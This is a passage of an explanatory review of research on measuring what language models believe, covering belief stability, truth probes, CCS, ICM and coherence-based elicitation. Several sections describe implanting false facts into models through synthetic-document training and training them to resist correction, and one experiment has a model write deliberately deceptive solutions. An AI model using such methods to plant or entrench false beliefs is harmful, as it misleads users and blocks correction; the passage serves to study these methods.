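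Another example is less convincing. A model correctly named Queen Emma as the co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii, but answered no when asked whether "Emma" is remembered as the founder of a hospital there. The second question gave only a first name, so the model may not have linked it to Queen Emma.

Xu and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5 32B 100 facts it hadn't known, and trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. Under pressure, it got 61% of the answers right, compared with 31% and 33% after two ordinary kinds of training. Training can therefore make an answer firmer, but the result doesn't show that knowing related facts does, because this method rewarded the model for ignoring its context, some of which was unrelated web text. As Xu and colleagues note, someone could use the same method to protect a false belief from correction.

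### Stability without an answer key

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) compares a model's beliefs with each other, so it doesn't need an answer key. It starts from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a belief is stable if it remains probable enough when we suppose anything else that the believer doesn't reject. It then grades a belief's stability by the share of these suppositions under which the belief remains probable enough.

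Suppose a model believes any statement to which it gives a probability above 0.5, and there are five other statements that it doesn't reject. When we assume each of these in turn, its probability that Oslo is in Norway is 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. The last figure comes from assuming that Oslo is in Sweden. The probability stays above 0.5 in four of the five cases, so the belief's stability is 0.8. The model's belief that Paris is in France could start out equally probable but stay above 0.5 in all five cases, which would give it a stability of 1.

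Dies and colleagues used truth probes to estimate these probabilities from the internal activations of 12 models as the models read sentences about cities, medicines and word meanings. A belief's own probability typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The researchers then paired beliefs that were about equally probable but differed in stability, and challenged the model's answer to each three times.

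The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was typically only one to three percentage points per challenge, and 11 of the 36 estimates were clearly above zero. Movement included cases where the model became more confident in its answer, so a belief could move without the model yielding to the challenge.

A false belief can be highly stable on this measure, which fixes one fault of the neighbour score. But the measure gives every supposition equal weight, and most are irrelevant to the belief. Supposing something about where the Indian city of Surat is, for example, shouldn't change the probability of a belief about where Oslo is. Some suppositions are even about invented places, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. If one of these dislodges a belief about a real city, the probe may be noisy or the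 model may be easily affected by irrelevant statements, and neither would tell us much about how the model's beliefs support each other.

Random noise can't be the whole explanation, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models. The correlations were modest, though, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31, and some of the agreement could come from using the same test sentences and the same kind of probe for every model.

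### Implanting false beliefs

When a model acquires a belief in ordinary training, we usually can't tell what it read about that fact and related ones. An investigator who implants the belief can control what the model reads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Some were plausible, such as the claim that Kansas voters in 2022 approved an amendment removing abortion protections (they rejected it). Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claims that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F and that honeybees can break the sound barrier.

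The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact.

| Method | What they did | Did the model use the fact in related tasks? | Did the fact survive challenges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Put a persuasive text before the conversation | Usually | Often not |
| Direct editing | Changed the model's weights to link a subject to a new property | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, plus 40,000 ordinary web pages | Usually | Usually, except for the least plausible facts |

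Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of related task. For the cake fact, a practical task was to write code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications concerned safety rules in commercial bakeries, which depend on how hot the ovens get. For a rough numerical estimate, the model had to give a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. The questions about implications never mentioned the false fact.

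They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles, by asking it to find errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and by having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

Prompted models used the false facts widely but often abandoned them when challenged. A model's answers about related matters can show how widely it applies a belief, but here they would have been a poor guide to whether it would keep that belief.

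Direct questions can also miss differences in how widely a model applies a belief. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how diverse they were. Models trained only on paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to use the fact in related tasks. So learning a fact in many settings seems to help a model apply it.

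The probability that the original model gave to the false option also predicted how well training on documents would work, explaining around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. This fits the idea that surrounding beliefs affect how firmly a model holds a new one, since an implausible fact contradicts more of them. But some false facts may have done better only because the model already gave them a higher probability before training.

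### Belief or pretence?

A model that had only learned to pretend to believe a false fact could pass many of these tests. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues created situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, since someone who is only pretending will usually stop when the pretence becomes dangerous. A model told to pretend that a false fact was true often went back to the truth. For the subtler falsehoods and the false reports of past events, the model trained on documents was much more likely to stick to the false fact.

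The implanted beliefs also carried over to other languages. The documents were all in English, but the models gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. If only English questions had activated the false facts, the answers would have differed.

Longer reasoning did little to weaken the beliefs. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues told Qwen3 32B to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering. The model rarely switched positions while reasoning. In one case, its reasoning included the common recommendation to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

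Detailed evidence had more effect than argument. When the model's web search returned a full account of the truth, its belief in the false fact fell substantially. However, for most kinds of fact, an unmodified model was about equally likely to abandon a true belief when its search returned a false account, so giving way to search results doesn't distinguish implanted beliefs from the model's other beliefs. Nor is giving way always a fault, because a model that held its beliefs firmly enough to resist all evidence couldn't correct its mistakes.

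### Two laws of gravity

One of the false facts was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Doubling the distance between two bodies would then reduce the force between them to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as under the real inverse-square law, and planets could not keep stable orbits. A model that fully believed the false law would have to change many of its answers about astronomy.

The model trained on documents about this law used the law to solve physics problems. The law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

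Someone who had seen only the model's calculations could have predicted its next calculation, but would probably have been wrong about how it would criticise a text. The model still had the inverse-square law, but the law it used depended on the task. This looks like fragmented belief. In an access table like those Elga and Rayo describe, solving problems and criticising a text would be separate rows.

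The wording of the request may also have contributed. In their examples, Slocum and colleagues tell the model that the text comes from a model with false beliefs, which invites it to find an error. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the false belief about Kansas received the same kind of request and still said that the amendment had passed. An investigator could test this by giving the gravity model a text that correctly states the inverse-square law and telling it that something in the text is false. If the model then rejected the law, it would probably be following the hint. If it defended the law, the case for two fragments would be stronger.

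### How far should a belief spread?

A false belief about gravity should change a model's answers about planets, but not its answers about cooking. If a test only counts how often an implanted fact appears in related answers, it can't detect changes in unrelated ones, so it can make the belief look better integrated than it is.

Slocum and colleagues found that their first version of document training made models bring up the implanted fact too often. A model with a false belief about a drug for ALS, a disease of the nervous system, included the drug in its advice on a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special label reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

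The scoring may also have favoured models that mentioned the fact explicitly. For the numerical estimates, the researchers told the judge, another language model, to look for specific details of the false account and to mark an answer as ambiguous if it mentioned neither version. They then excluded the ambiguous answers. An answer that used a higher oven temperature in its calculation without saying so might therefore have been excluded, while one that recited details from the model's training documents would have counted.

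Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, report that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. They asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, and a river made up for the test. None of the answers depended on the implanted fact, so the change was damage rather than evidence that the belief had spread. A test of how a belief spreads should therefore include questions whose answers ought to stay the same.

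### Facts supplied in the prompt

Training a new model for every false fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the marked part of the prompt before each document. Then they put new false facts there, including that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. They asked the model to plan a visit to Canada's capital, taking the altitude into account, and to estimate the city's elevation.

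The "belief rate" is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the original model's rate was 0.09. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On causal implications and numerical estimates, the trained model came close to models trained on each fact separately, except for facts about events after its original training data ended.

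The model had never trained on documents about these new facts, so it must have worked out their consequences as it answered. A model's answers about related facts can therefore fit together even when it has no stored network of beliefs around the fact. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that reliable sources disagreed, it also gave up the new fact more often than models that had trained on that fact alone.

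The belief rate counts any mention of the prompt as a failure, which is questionable because someone can believe a newspaper report and still say where she read it. For a recent event, the prompt may be the model's only source, so citing it would be reasonable.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt, even in its reasoning. The belief rate rose again and nearly matched that of separately trained models on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. Readings of its internal activations gave no sign that it represented the fact as false, which is some evidence against this explanation. Still, they concede that training against their own measure makes the results harder to trust.

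## Can agreement among answers reveal what a model takes to be true?

The tests described so far check how well a model's answers fit together. Some researchers instead search for the set of answers that fits together best and treat that set as what the model knows. If this works, it could reveal what a model takes to be true even when the model says something else or when nobody knows the right answer.

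The approach assumes that truth has a structure that nothing else shares. For instance, a statement and its denial can't both be true, and knowing some truths usually makes others easier to guess. Much of the debate since 2022 has been about what else has this structure.

### A direction that behaves like truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it reads. CCS trains a probe without labels, whereas an ordinary truth probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false.

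The investigator writes out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". One of these texts is true and the other is false, though the investigator may not know which. The model reads both, and the probe turns its activations into two probabilities: p⁺, that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, that the "No" version is true. Training then makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the questions:

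(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make this term zero by assigning every answer a probability of 0.5, so the right-hand term measures confidence and penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
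| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

This formula favors extreme probabilities. If a model were 60% sure of an answer, a probe that reported 0.60 and 0.40 would have a higher loss than one that reported 0.99 and 0.01, so we can't read the probe's outputs as the model's credences. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every question leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can sort texts into two groups, but we need other information to identify which group is true.

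On ten datasets, CCS was more accurate than asking the models directly. This suggested that the models' activations contained knowledge their answers didn't fully express.

### Other things that behave like truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features fit the consistency pattern as well as truth does. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version of a question and 0 to the "No" version if the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse if it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, the lowest possible, even though its outputs don't depend on which answer is true.

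The proof concerns what the formula allows. A simple probe can find only features that the activations represent in a convenient form, so it might never find a rule this odd in practice. But in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, probes often found the most prominent feature of the text rather than what the model takes to be true. Examples include the presence of extra words and whether an answer agreed with a character in the prompt.

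A more worrying possibility is that a probe has learned to recognise popular opinion. Many people wrongly believe that the colour red enrages bulls. On the question of whether it does, such a probe would give 0.99 to "Yes" and 0.01 to "No", and its loss would be as low as that of a probe that answered correctly. The two probes would agree on most questions, so a test with a few hundred uncontroversial facts would hardly distinguish them.

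Adding more rules of logic would eliminate some rival candidates for what the model takes to be true, but not the opinions of a coherent person who is wrong, because those satisfy every rule. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

The two texts in each pair end in different words, so a probe could achieve a low loss just by checking whether the last word was "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. But Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, point out that the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge. They proposed sorting the pairs into clusters and subtracting a separate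 average for each cluster, to remove more of the unwanted features.

### Do truth probes follow logic?

If a probe detects truth, its outputs should be logically consistent even on statements it wasn't trained on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests this with four kinds of probe. The researchers trained them on labelled affirmative statements about a topic, such as which countries various cities are in, and tested them on the denials of those statements. They counted a probe as successful if its concordance index was above 0.5, meaning it ranked true statements above false ones more often than chance.

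| Model | Topics on which probes succeeded with denials |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to follow instructions | 6 of 6 |

Earlier researchers had also seen probes fail on denials and had blamed the probes. These results suggest the failures came from the language models instead, because the kind of probe made little difference once the model was reasonably capable. A weak model may have no single representation of truth that covers both a statement and its denial. However, a probe only slightly better than a coin toss would have counted as a success.

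The researchers then trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with affirmative statements and denials, and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". The probes did better than chance with both connectives, but were clearly worse with "or" on three of the six topics. The probes also worked on exam questions, trivia questions and questions about a passage in the prompt. On the exam questions, probes trained on simple statements generally did better than probes trained on exam questions. The results barely changed when the prompt included some examples with wrong answers, so the probes seem to respond to the final answer and not the text as a whole.

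A probe could in principle learn to detect truth even if the model's activations didn't represent it. To check, the researchers gave the model random weights and trained the probes again. The concordance index on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the structure the probes had found came from the model's training.

In a last experiment, the model answered each trivia question 20 times and was right 55.3% of the time. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. It therefore accepted about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones, which makes it a modest filter for errors. Accepting a wrong answer isn't necessarily a fault, though, because a good probe of the model's beliefs should accept a falsehood that the model sincerely takes to be true.

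The researchers concede that their probes probably detect a mixture of truth and widely accepted opinion. They also did not test whether the model uses what the probes detect.

### When does an internal state count as a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions an internal representation should meet before we treat it as belief-like.

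| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is usually right where we would expect the model to know the answer |
| Coherence | It is logically consistent, including when the wording changes |
| Uniformity | It works across different subjects |
| Use | It guides what the model says and does |

They argue that researchers have gone wrong by relying on one condition at a time. CCS searches for coherence and can identify popular opinion instead of the model's beliefs. Supervised probes aim at accuracy and can learn a feature that happens to accompany truth in the training set. Use matters most for distinguishing a belief from a record. An encyclopedia on a shelf may be accurate, coherent and uniform, but its owner doesn't believe its contents unless they affect what she does.

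Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, applied the conditions to probes used to check whether models believe their own denials of being sentient. Their main worry was that a probe might only predict whether the model was about to say "Yes". They therefore trained the probes partly on cases where they had told the model to answer "Yes" to everything, or "No" to everything, so that its answer could differ from the truth. After testing, they judged that the probes seemed to satisfy accuracy, uniformity and use, but coherence only partly.

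The evidence that models use the states these probes detect is weaker than the evidence that the probes are accurate. The readings of one kind of probe stayed stable when researchers instructed the model to give false answers. This shows that the probe wasn't just anticipating the next word, but also that the state it detected didn't determine the answer in those cases. A more direct test is to alter the state and see whether the answers change. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this with one kind of probe and found that altering the state along the direction the probe identified strongly affected what models said.

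### Several probes at once

CCS reads each statement with one probe and compares it with one denial. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) suggests using many probes on different layers of the model, several phrasings, and several related events. The consistency term then becomes the distance between all these readings and the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar measured a similar distance for a model's stated probabilities.

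Suppose one probe gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.1 to its denial, while another gives 0.3 and 0.7. Each pair adds up to one, so each probe looks consistent by itself, but the two probes conflict. The coherent probabilities closest to all four readings are 0.6 and 0.4. Each reading is off by 0.3, so the squared distances add up to 0.36.

Hess and Levine suspect that a model's beliefs, where it has any, come from internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. If the remaining inconsistency is close to zero, we might say the model has beliefs about the events in question, though these could be uncertain, as when every probe puts the chance of heads at 50%. If the inconsistency stays large, the model may have no belief about these events, or the probes may have found the wrong rules of thumb.

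This idea is useful because most methods assume that there is a belief to find. But a large inconsistency could also mean that the model has two fragments of belief that disagree. To distinguish this from having no belief, an investigator could check whether the readings disagree haphazardly or vary systematically with something such as the subject or style of the question. A small inconsistency can also mislead, because training probes to agree can make them agree about something other than truth. The investigator should at least measure the remaining inconsistency on questions the probes weren't trained on.

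### Letting the model mark its own answers

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search a model's answers instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), takes a list of claims, such as "San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston", and looks for the best way to label each one true or false without using an answer key.

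The score for a set of labels depends mainly on mutual predictability, which is how well the model can infer each label from all the others:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here D is the whole set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The model itself is now the observer who predicts the answers. To calculate one term, the investigator shows the model every other claim with its label, then shows it xᵢ and records the probability it gives to yᵢ. If the labels follow a concept the model recognises, it can work out the concept from the other examples and predict the missing label with confidence.

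Unfortunately, identical labels are the easiest to predict. Suppose half of 100 claims are true, and the model assigns each correct label a probability of 0.9 when shown the other 99. If all 100 claims are labeled "True" instead, the model might assign each label a probability of 0.99, because it matches all the others.

| Labels | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
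| Random | 0.5 | −69.3 |
| Correct | 0.9 | −10.5 |
| All "True" | 0.99 | −1.0 |

ICM therefore adds a logical constraint. For questions of fact and mathematics, two different answers to one question can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". The full score is αP(D) − I(D), where I(D) counts the contradictions and α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50, which makes each contradiction cheap, and they found that the penalty alone left many contradictions in place. The search therefore also repairs them directly:

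1. Label a few claims at random. Eight worked well.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label. Sometimes pick a labelled one again, so that the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
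5. Keep the result if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount d, keep the result anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on.

The last step stops the search from settling too early on a mediocre set. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search accepts a drop of 5 points about 61% of the time at the first iteration, but about 2% at the thousandth.

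They tested ICM on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and Alpaca contains pairs of replies to a request, from which the model must pick the more helpful and harmless reply. They labelled a training set with ICM, trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels, and measured accuracy on new examples.

| Benchmark | Model without examples | CCS | ICM | Human-supplied labels |
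|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | about 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The human-supplied labels were the correct answers for TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and one person's judgment of each pair for Alpaca. ICM beat the Alpaca labels. The figures for CCS are inflated because Wen and colleagues used the answer key to choose the best layer and to decide which of the probe's two groups was the true one.

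The logical constraint was essential on Alpaca, where the search almost always gave every example the same label without it. On TruthfulQA this rarely happened, and removing the constraint lowered accuracy only moderately. The researchers conclude that the method's accuracy comes mostly from mutual predictability. Starting the search with entirely wrong labels also reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately.

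Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models learned less from these labels than from ICM's, perhaps because ICM's mistakes matched what the model took to be true. If so, the result is good evidence that ICM recovers a model's own view, including its errors. But ICM searches for labels that are easy to infer from one another, so its labels may have been clearer examples whether or not the model believed them.

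They also used ICM to train an assistant, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with ICM, trained a second model on the labels to judge replies, and rewarded the assistant for replies that the second model preferred. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on conversation and safety but worse on mathematics and programming.

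### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues illustrate the method with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same pair comparing cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Labelling the pro-honesty and pro-correctness claims true and the other two false satisfies the logical constraint and follows a single concept. Reversing every label does too, since "more harmful" is as good a concept as "more harmless". The model's predictions favour the intended labels because the model has learned what the words in the claims mean.

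ICM therefore finds a concept that the model already associates with the prompt. Wen and colleagues built a task to show what happens when the model has no such association. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and always labeled that poem the better one. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The search was bound to fail because nothing in the task indicated this preference, and a person guessing would have done no better. But the search can still return labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another, perhaps because they match what the model considers good poetry. An investigator without the answer key would then have no reason to doubt that the labels followed the intended concept.

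### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks make such methods look better than they are. The benchmarks often contain no feature more prominent than truth, have roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, and include only questions that have answers. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, other probes, and prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models. No method performed reliably well on any of the three challenges.

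One experiment made a rival feature prominent by giving a model two solutions to a mathematics problem and adding that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. Features that mattered more to the model seemed to interfere more. Laurito and colleagues' separate averages for each cluster did not appreciably improve accuracy when the professor's opinion was included.

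A test on statements by politicians is closer to the question of belief. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether each statement was factually correct, most methods produced labels that matched whether it was left-wing better than whether it was true. The exception was a group of probes voting together. Political positions cluster, like the attitudes Converse studied, so a search for labels that fit together can easily find political leaning before it finds truth.

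Unbalanced data caused a different problem. An investigator who wants to find malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless examples to learn from. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them had a concordance index above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B.

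Unexpectedly, CCS did as well as or better than it did with a balanced set when it was trained only on wrong solutions to mathematics problems, but much worse when it was trained only on right ones. If every claim in the training data is wrong, then every text ending in "Yes" is false and every text ending in "No" is true, so subtracting the average of each group should remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word. Until someone explains why wrong and right solutions gave such different results, it is hard to predict when the method will work.

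The third challenge was to recognise questions without an answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be the case, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. No method came close to doing this, although some ranked the mathematics well. In some cases the test was partly to blame, because the two kinds of text were so different that the methods separated mathematics from politics instead of true from false. The problem is still serious for anyone studying beliefs, because a method that labels every claim true or false will attribute an opinion to the model whether or not it has one.

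Canavan and colleagues hoped to improve results by combining the search for consistency with labels on easy questions, or by combining many different probes. Both methods helped in some cases, but neither was reliable.

They did not test ICM itself. They used a substitute that needs less compute, in which the model labeled all the examples and then relabeled them several times, each time after seeing its previous labels. An earlier study had found that this produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. However, the substitute has no step for repairing contradictions, so ICM might do better on some of the tests. Stronger models might also do better if truth becomes more prominent in their activations as they improve, though a professor's opinion might become more prominent too.

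### Could a false story fit together best?

A conspiracy theory can be so coherent that anyone who knows it can predict most of its followers' answers from a few. Critics of methods like ICM therefore worry that a search for coherence could produce answers that fit together well but are false.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical defence. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. That probability is the probability of one answer, multiplied by the probability of a second given the first, then by the probability of a third given those two, and so on. The most coherent set also takes the fewest bits to describe, so they think of it as the set with the simplest underlying pattern.

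The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most likely answer to each question. In one example, there is a 30% chance that a person puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise, the person chooses mustard or something else for burgers and ketchup or something else for fries, with a 35% chance of each option. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, but the most likely pair is mayonnaise on both, because the four pairs without mayonnaise have a probability of only 17.5% each. A search for coherence can therefore overrule individual answers, which is how it could correct a model's scattered mistakes.

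Qiu and colleagues reply that the search uses the probabilities of a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so a story that contradicts this text starts with a low probability. They support this with a theorem about learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Among methods that favour answers with short descriptions, the best guaranteed accuracy comes from measuring the descriptions with the closest available approximation to the source of the data. They argue that in practice this approximation is a model trained on as much text as possible.

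They acknowledge that the theorem concerns a guaranteed minimum in the worst case, and that a method with a better minimum can still do worse on typical problems. The theorem also assumes some labelled examples, and their explanation of why the search works without any is a conjecture.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues gives the defence some support. They had GPT-5 solve hard mathematics problems, sometimes honestly and sometimes with instructions to be wrong but convincing, and used a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, to judge the solutions. The small model assigned the deceptive solutions higher probability than the honest ones when it was given them one at a time. But when it was given several solutions on related topics together, the honest ones raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did. This suggests that comparing answers can help even a judge too weak to follow the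 mathematics.

Qiu and colleagues tested only separate lies, because GPT-5 had no incentive to make its errors in one solution support its errors in another. A model that planned its lies to support each other would be harder to catch, so the paper goes too far in concluding that being plausible across many related questions at once is equivalent to being truthful.

### How far does the training text anchor the search?

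The defence anchors the search to text, which can be false. In the theorem, accuracy means agreement with the source of the data. If that source is human writing, the guarantee is about agreement with what people write, so the search could recover a mistake that most writers share. A search over a fixed list of questions also makes no new observations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that wrong ideologies eventually conflict with new observations, as the moral defence of slavery conflicted with the idea of universal human rights.

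Their condition for success also seems too weak. They say that the true set of answers must be more coherent than the average set the model would produce, and that otherwise the search may end at a set that is coherent but false. But the search looks for the most coherent set, and a false set can be more coherent than a true one that is itself well above average.

Suppose a model has to fill in the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about a medical doctrine that is wrong on all of them. It assigns a 90% chance that the answers come from an ordinary person, who gets each one right 85% of the time, and a 10% chance that they come from a believer, who gives the doctrine's answer 99% of the time.

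| Set of answers | Probability of the whole set | Coherence (log₂) |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 0.9 × 0.85²⁰ = 0.035 | −4.8 |
| All doctrinal | 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.082 | −3.6 |
| Average set from the model | varies | −11.6 |

The true set of answers is far more coherent than average, so the condition holds, but the doctrine's set is even more coherent because believers agree with one another more reliably than ordinary people agree with the truth. If we had asked the model each question separately, it would have given the true answer a probability of about 77% every time. Searching for coherence would therefore replace 20 right answers with 20 wrong ones.

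If believers were rarer, the defence would work. At one in a million, the doctrinal set would have a probability of less than 0.000001, and the true set would score far higher. ICM's score lacks this protection because mutual predictability measures how probable each answer is given all the others. However rare believers are, 19 doctrinal answers would be strong enough evidence of one that the model would give the twentieth a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the last answer in the true set. Qiu and colleagues describe the two scores as closely related, and for many sets of answers they are, but they diverge when a set contains falsehoods that strongly predict one another and that few people believe.

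In practice, ICM might still avoid the doctrine. It starts from a few random labels and adds one at a time, so it may reach the true set and stay there without finding a false set that scores higher. It would then have reached the true labels because of where its search started rather than how it scores them, and a more thorough search could give worse answers.

Something similar happened to style in one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 questions about science and four about personal troubles, then had it repeatedly rewrite each answer in light of the others. The answers converged on the style of the four emotional ones, even though the 12 science questions called for a different style. By the end, the model was calling photosynthesis an invitation to explore the "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose the clearest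 of three set-ups, and they measured style, not accuracy.

The search can also go on for too long. Using it to improve a small Llama model's answers to mathematics problems raised accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but it came at very different points in different runs. The paper recommends stopping early when accuracy begins to decline, though finding the best round or detecting a decline requires an answer key.

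The defence therefore seems to hold for a model whose mistakes are scattered and whose training text mostly supports the truth. TruthfulQA fits this fairly well, since its misconceptions concern many unrelated subjects and don't support one another. The defence is much weaker where false answers form a consistent set. An investigator could test this by running ICM on claims about astrology or homeopathy, which each have a large and consistent literature, with a prompt that asks only whether each claim is true. It would help to start the search many times, from true labels, random labels and the labels a believer would give. If every search ended at the same answers, those answers would be a better candidate for what the model takes to be true than the highest-scoring answers from a single run.

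## What else could make answers predictable or unpredictable?

A search for the answers that fit together best can find answers that follow a popular doctrine or share a style of writing. Measuring how well answers predict one another can also mislead, because a model with a firm view can give answers that barely predict one another, and answers that no single view connects can still predict one another well.

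### How much agreement does noise allow?

A model's answers are partly random. If its answers to a question don't reliably predict its answers when the same question is asked again, they can't reliably predict its answers to anything else. So if an investigator asks a model two questions about each of 100 patients and the answers have a correlation of only 0.60, randomness may be part of the reason it isn't higher.

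A question's repeat reliability is the correlation between its answers the first time and the second time, across the same patients. Say this is 0.8 for one question and 0.5 for the other. We can think of each answer as a stable part, which is the same every time, plus noise. Reliability is then the share of the variance that comes from the stable part. If the investigator asks the two questions in separate conversations, the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, so only the stable parts can produce a correlation:

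observed correlation = correlation of the stable parts × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The correlation between the stable parts can't be above 1, so we can't expect the observed correlation to exceed √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. This limit is called a noise ceiling. Dividing the observed 0.60 by the ceiling, which is called the correction for attenuation, gives a correlation of about 0.95 between the stable parts of the answers.

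Lin notes that established questionnaires for people commonly have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90, and that many measurements of language models fall well below that under realistic conditions. A weak correlation between a model's answers is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has also measured how consistently the model answers the same question when it is repeated.

Averaging repeated answers to a question raises the ceiling. If a single answer has reliability r, the average of n answers has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). Averaging four answers to the noisier question therefore raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the ceiling from 0.63 to 0.80.

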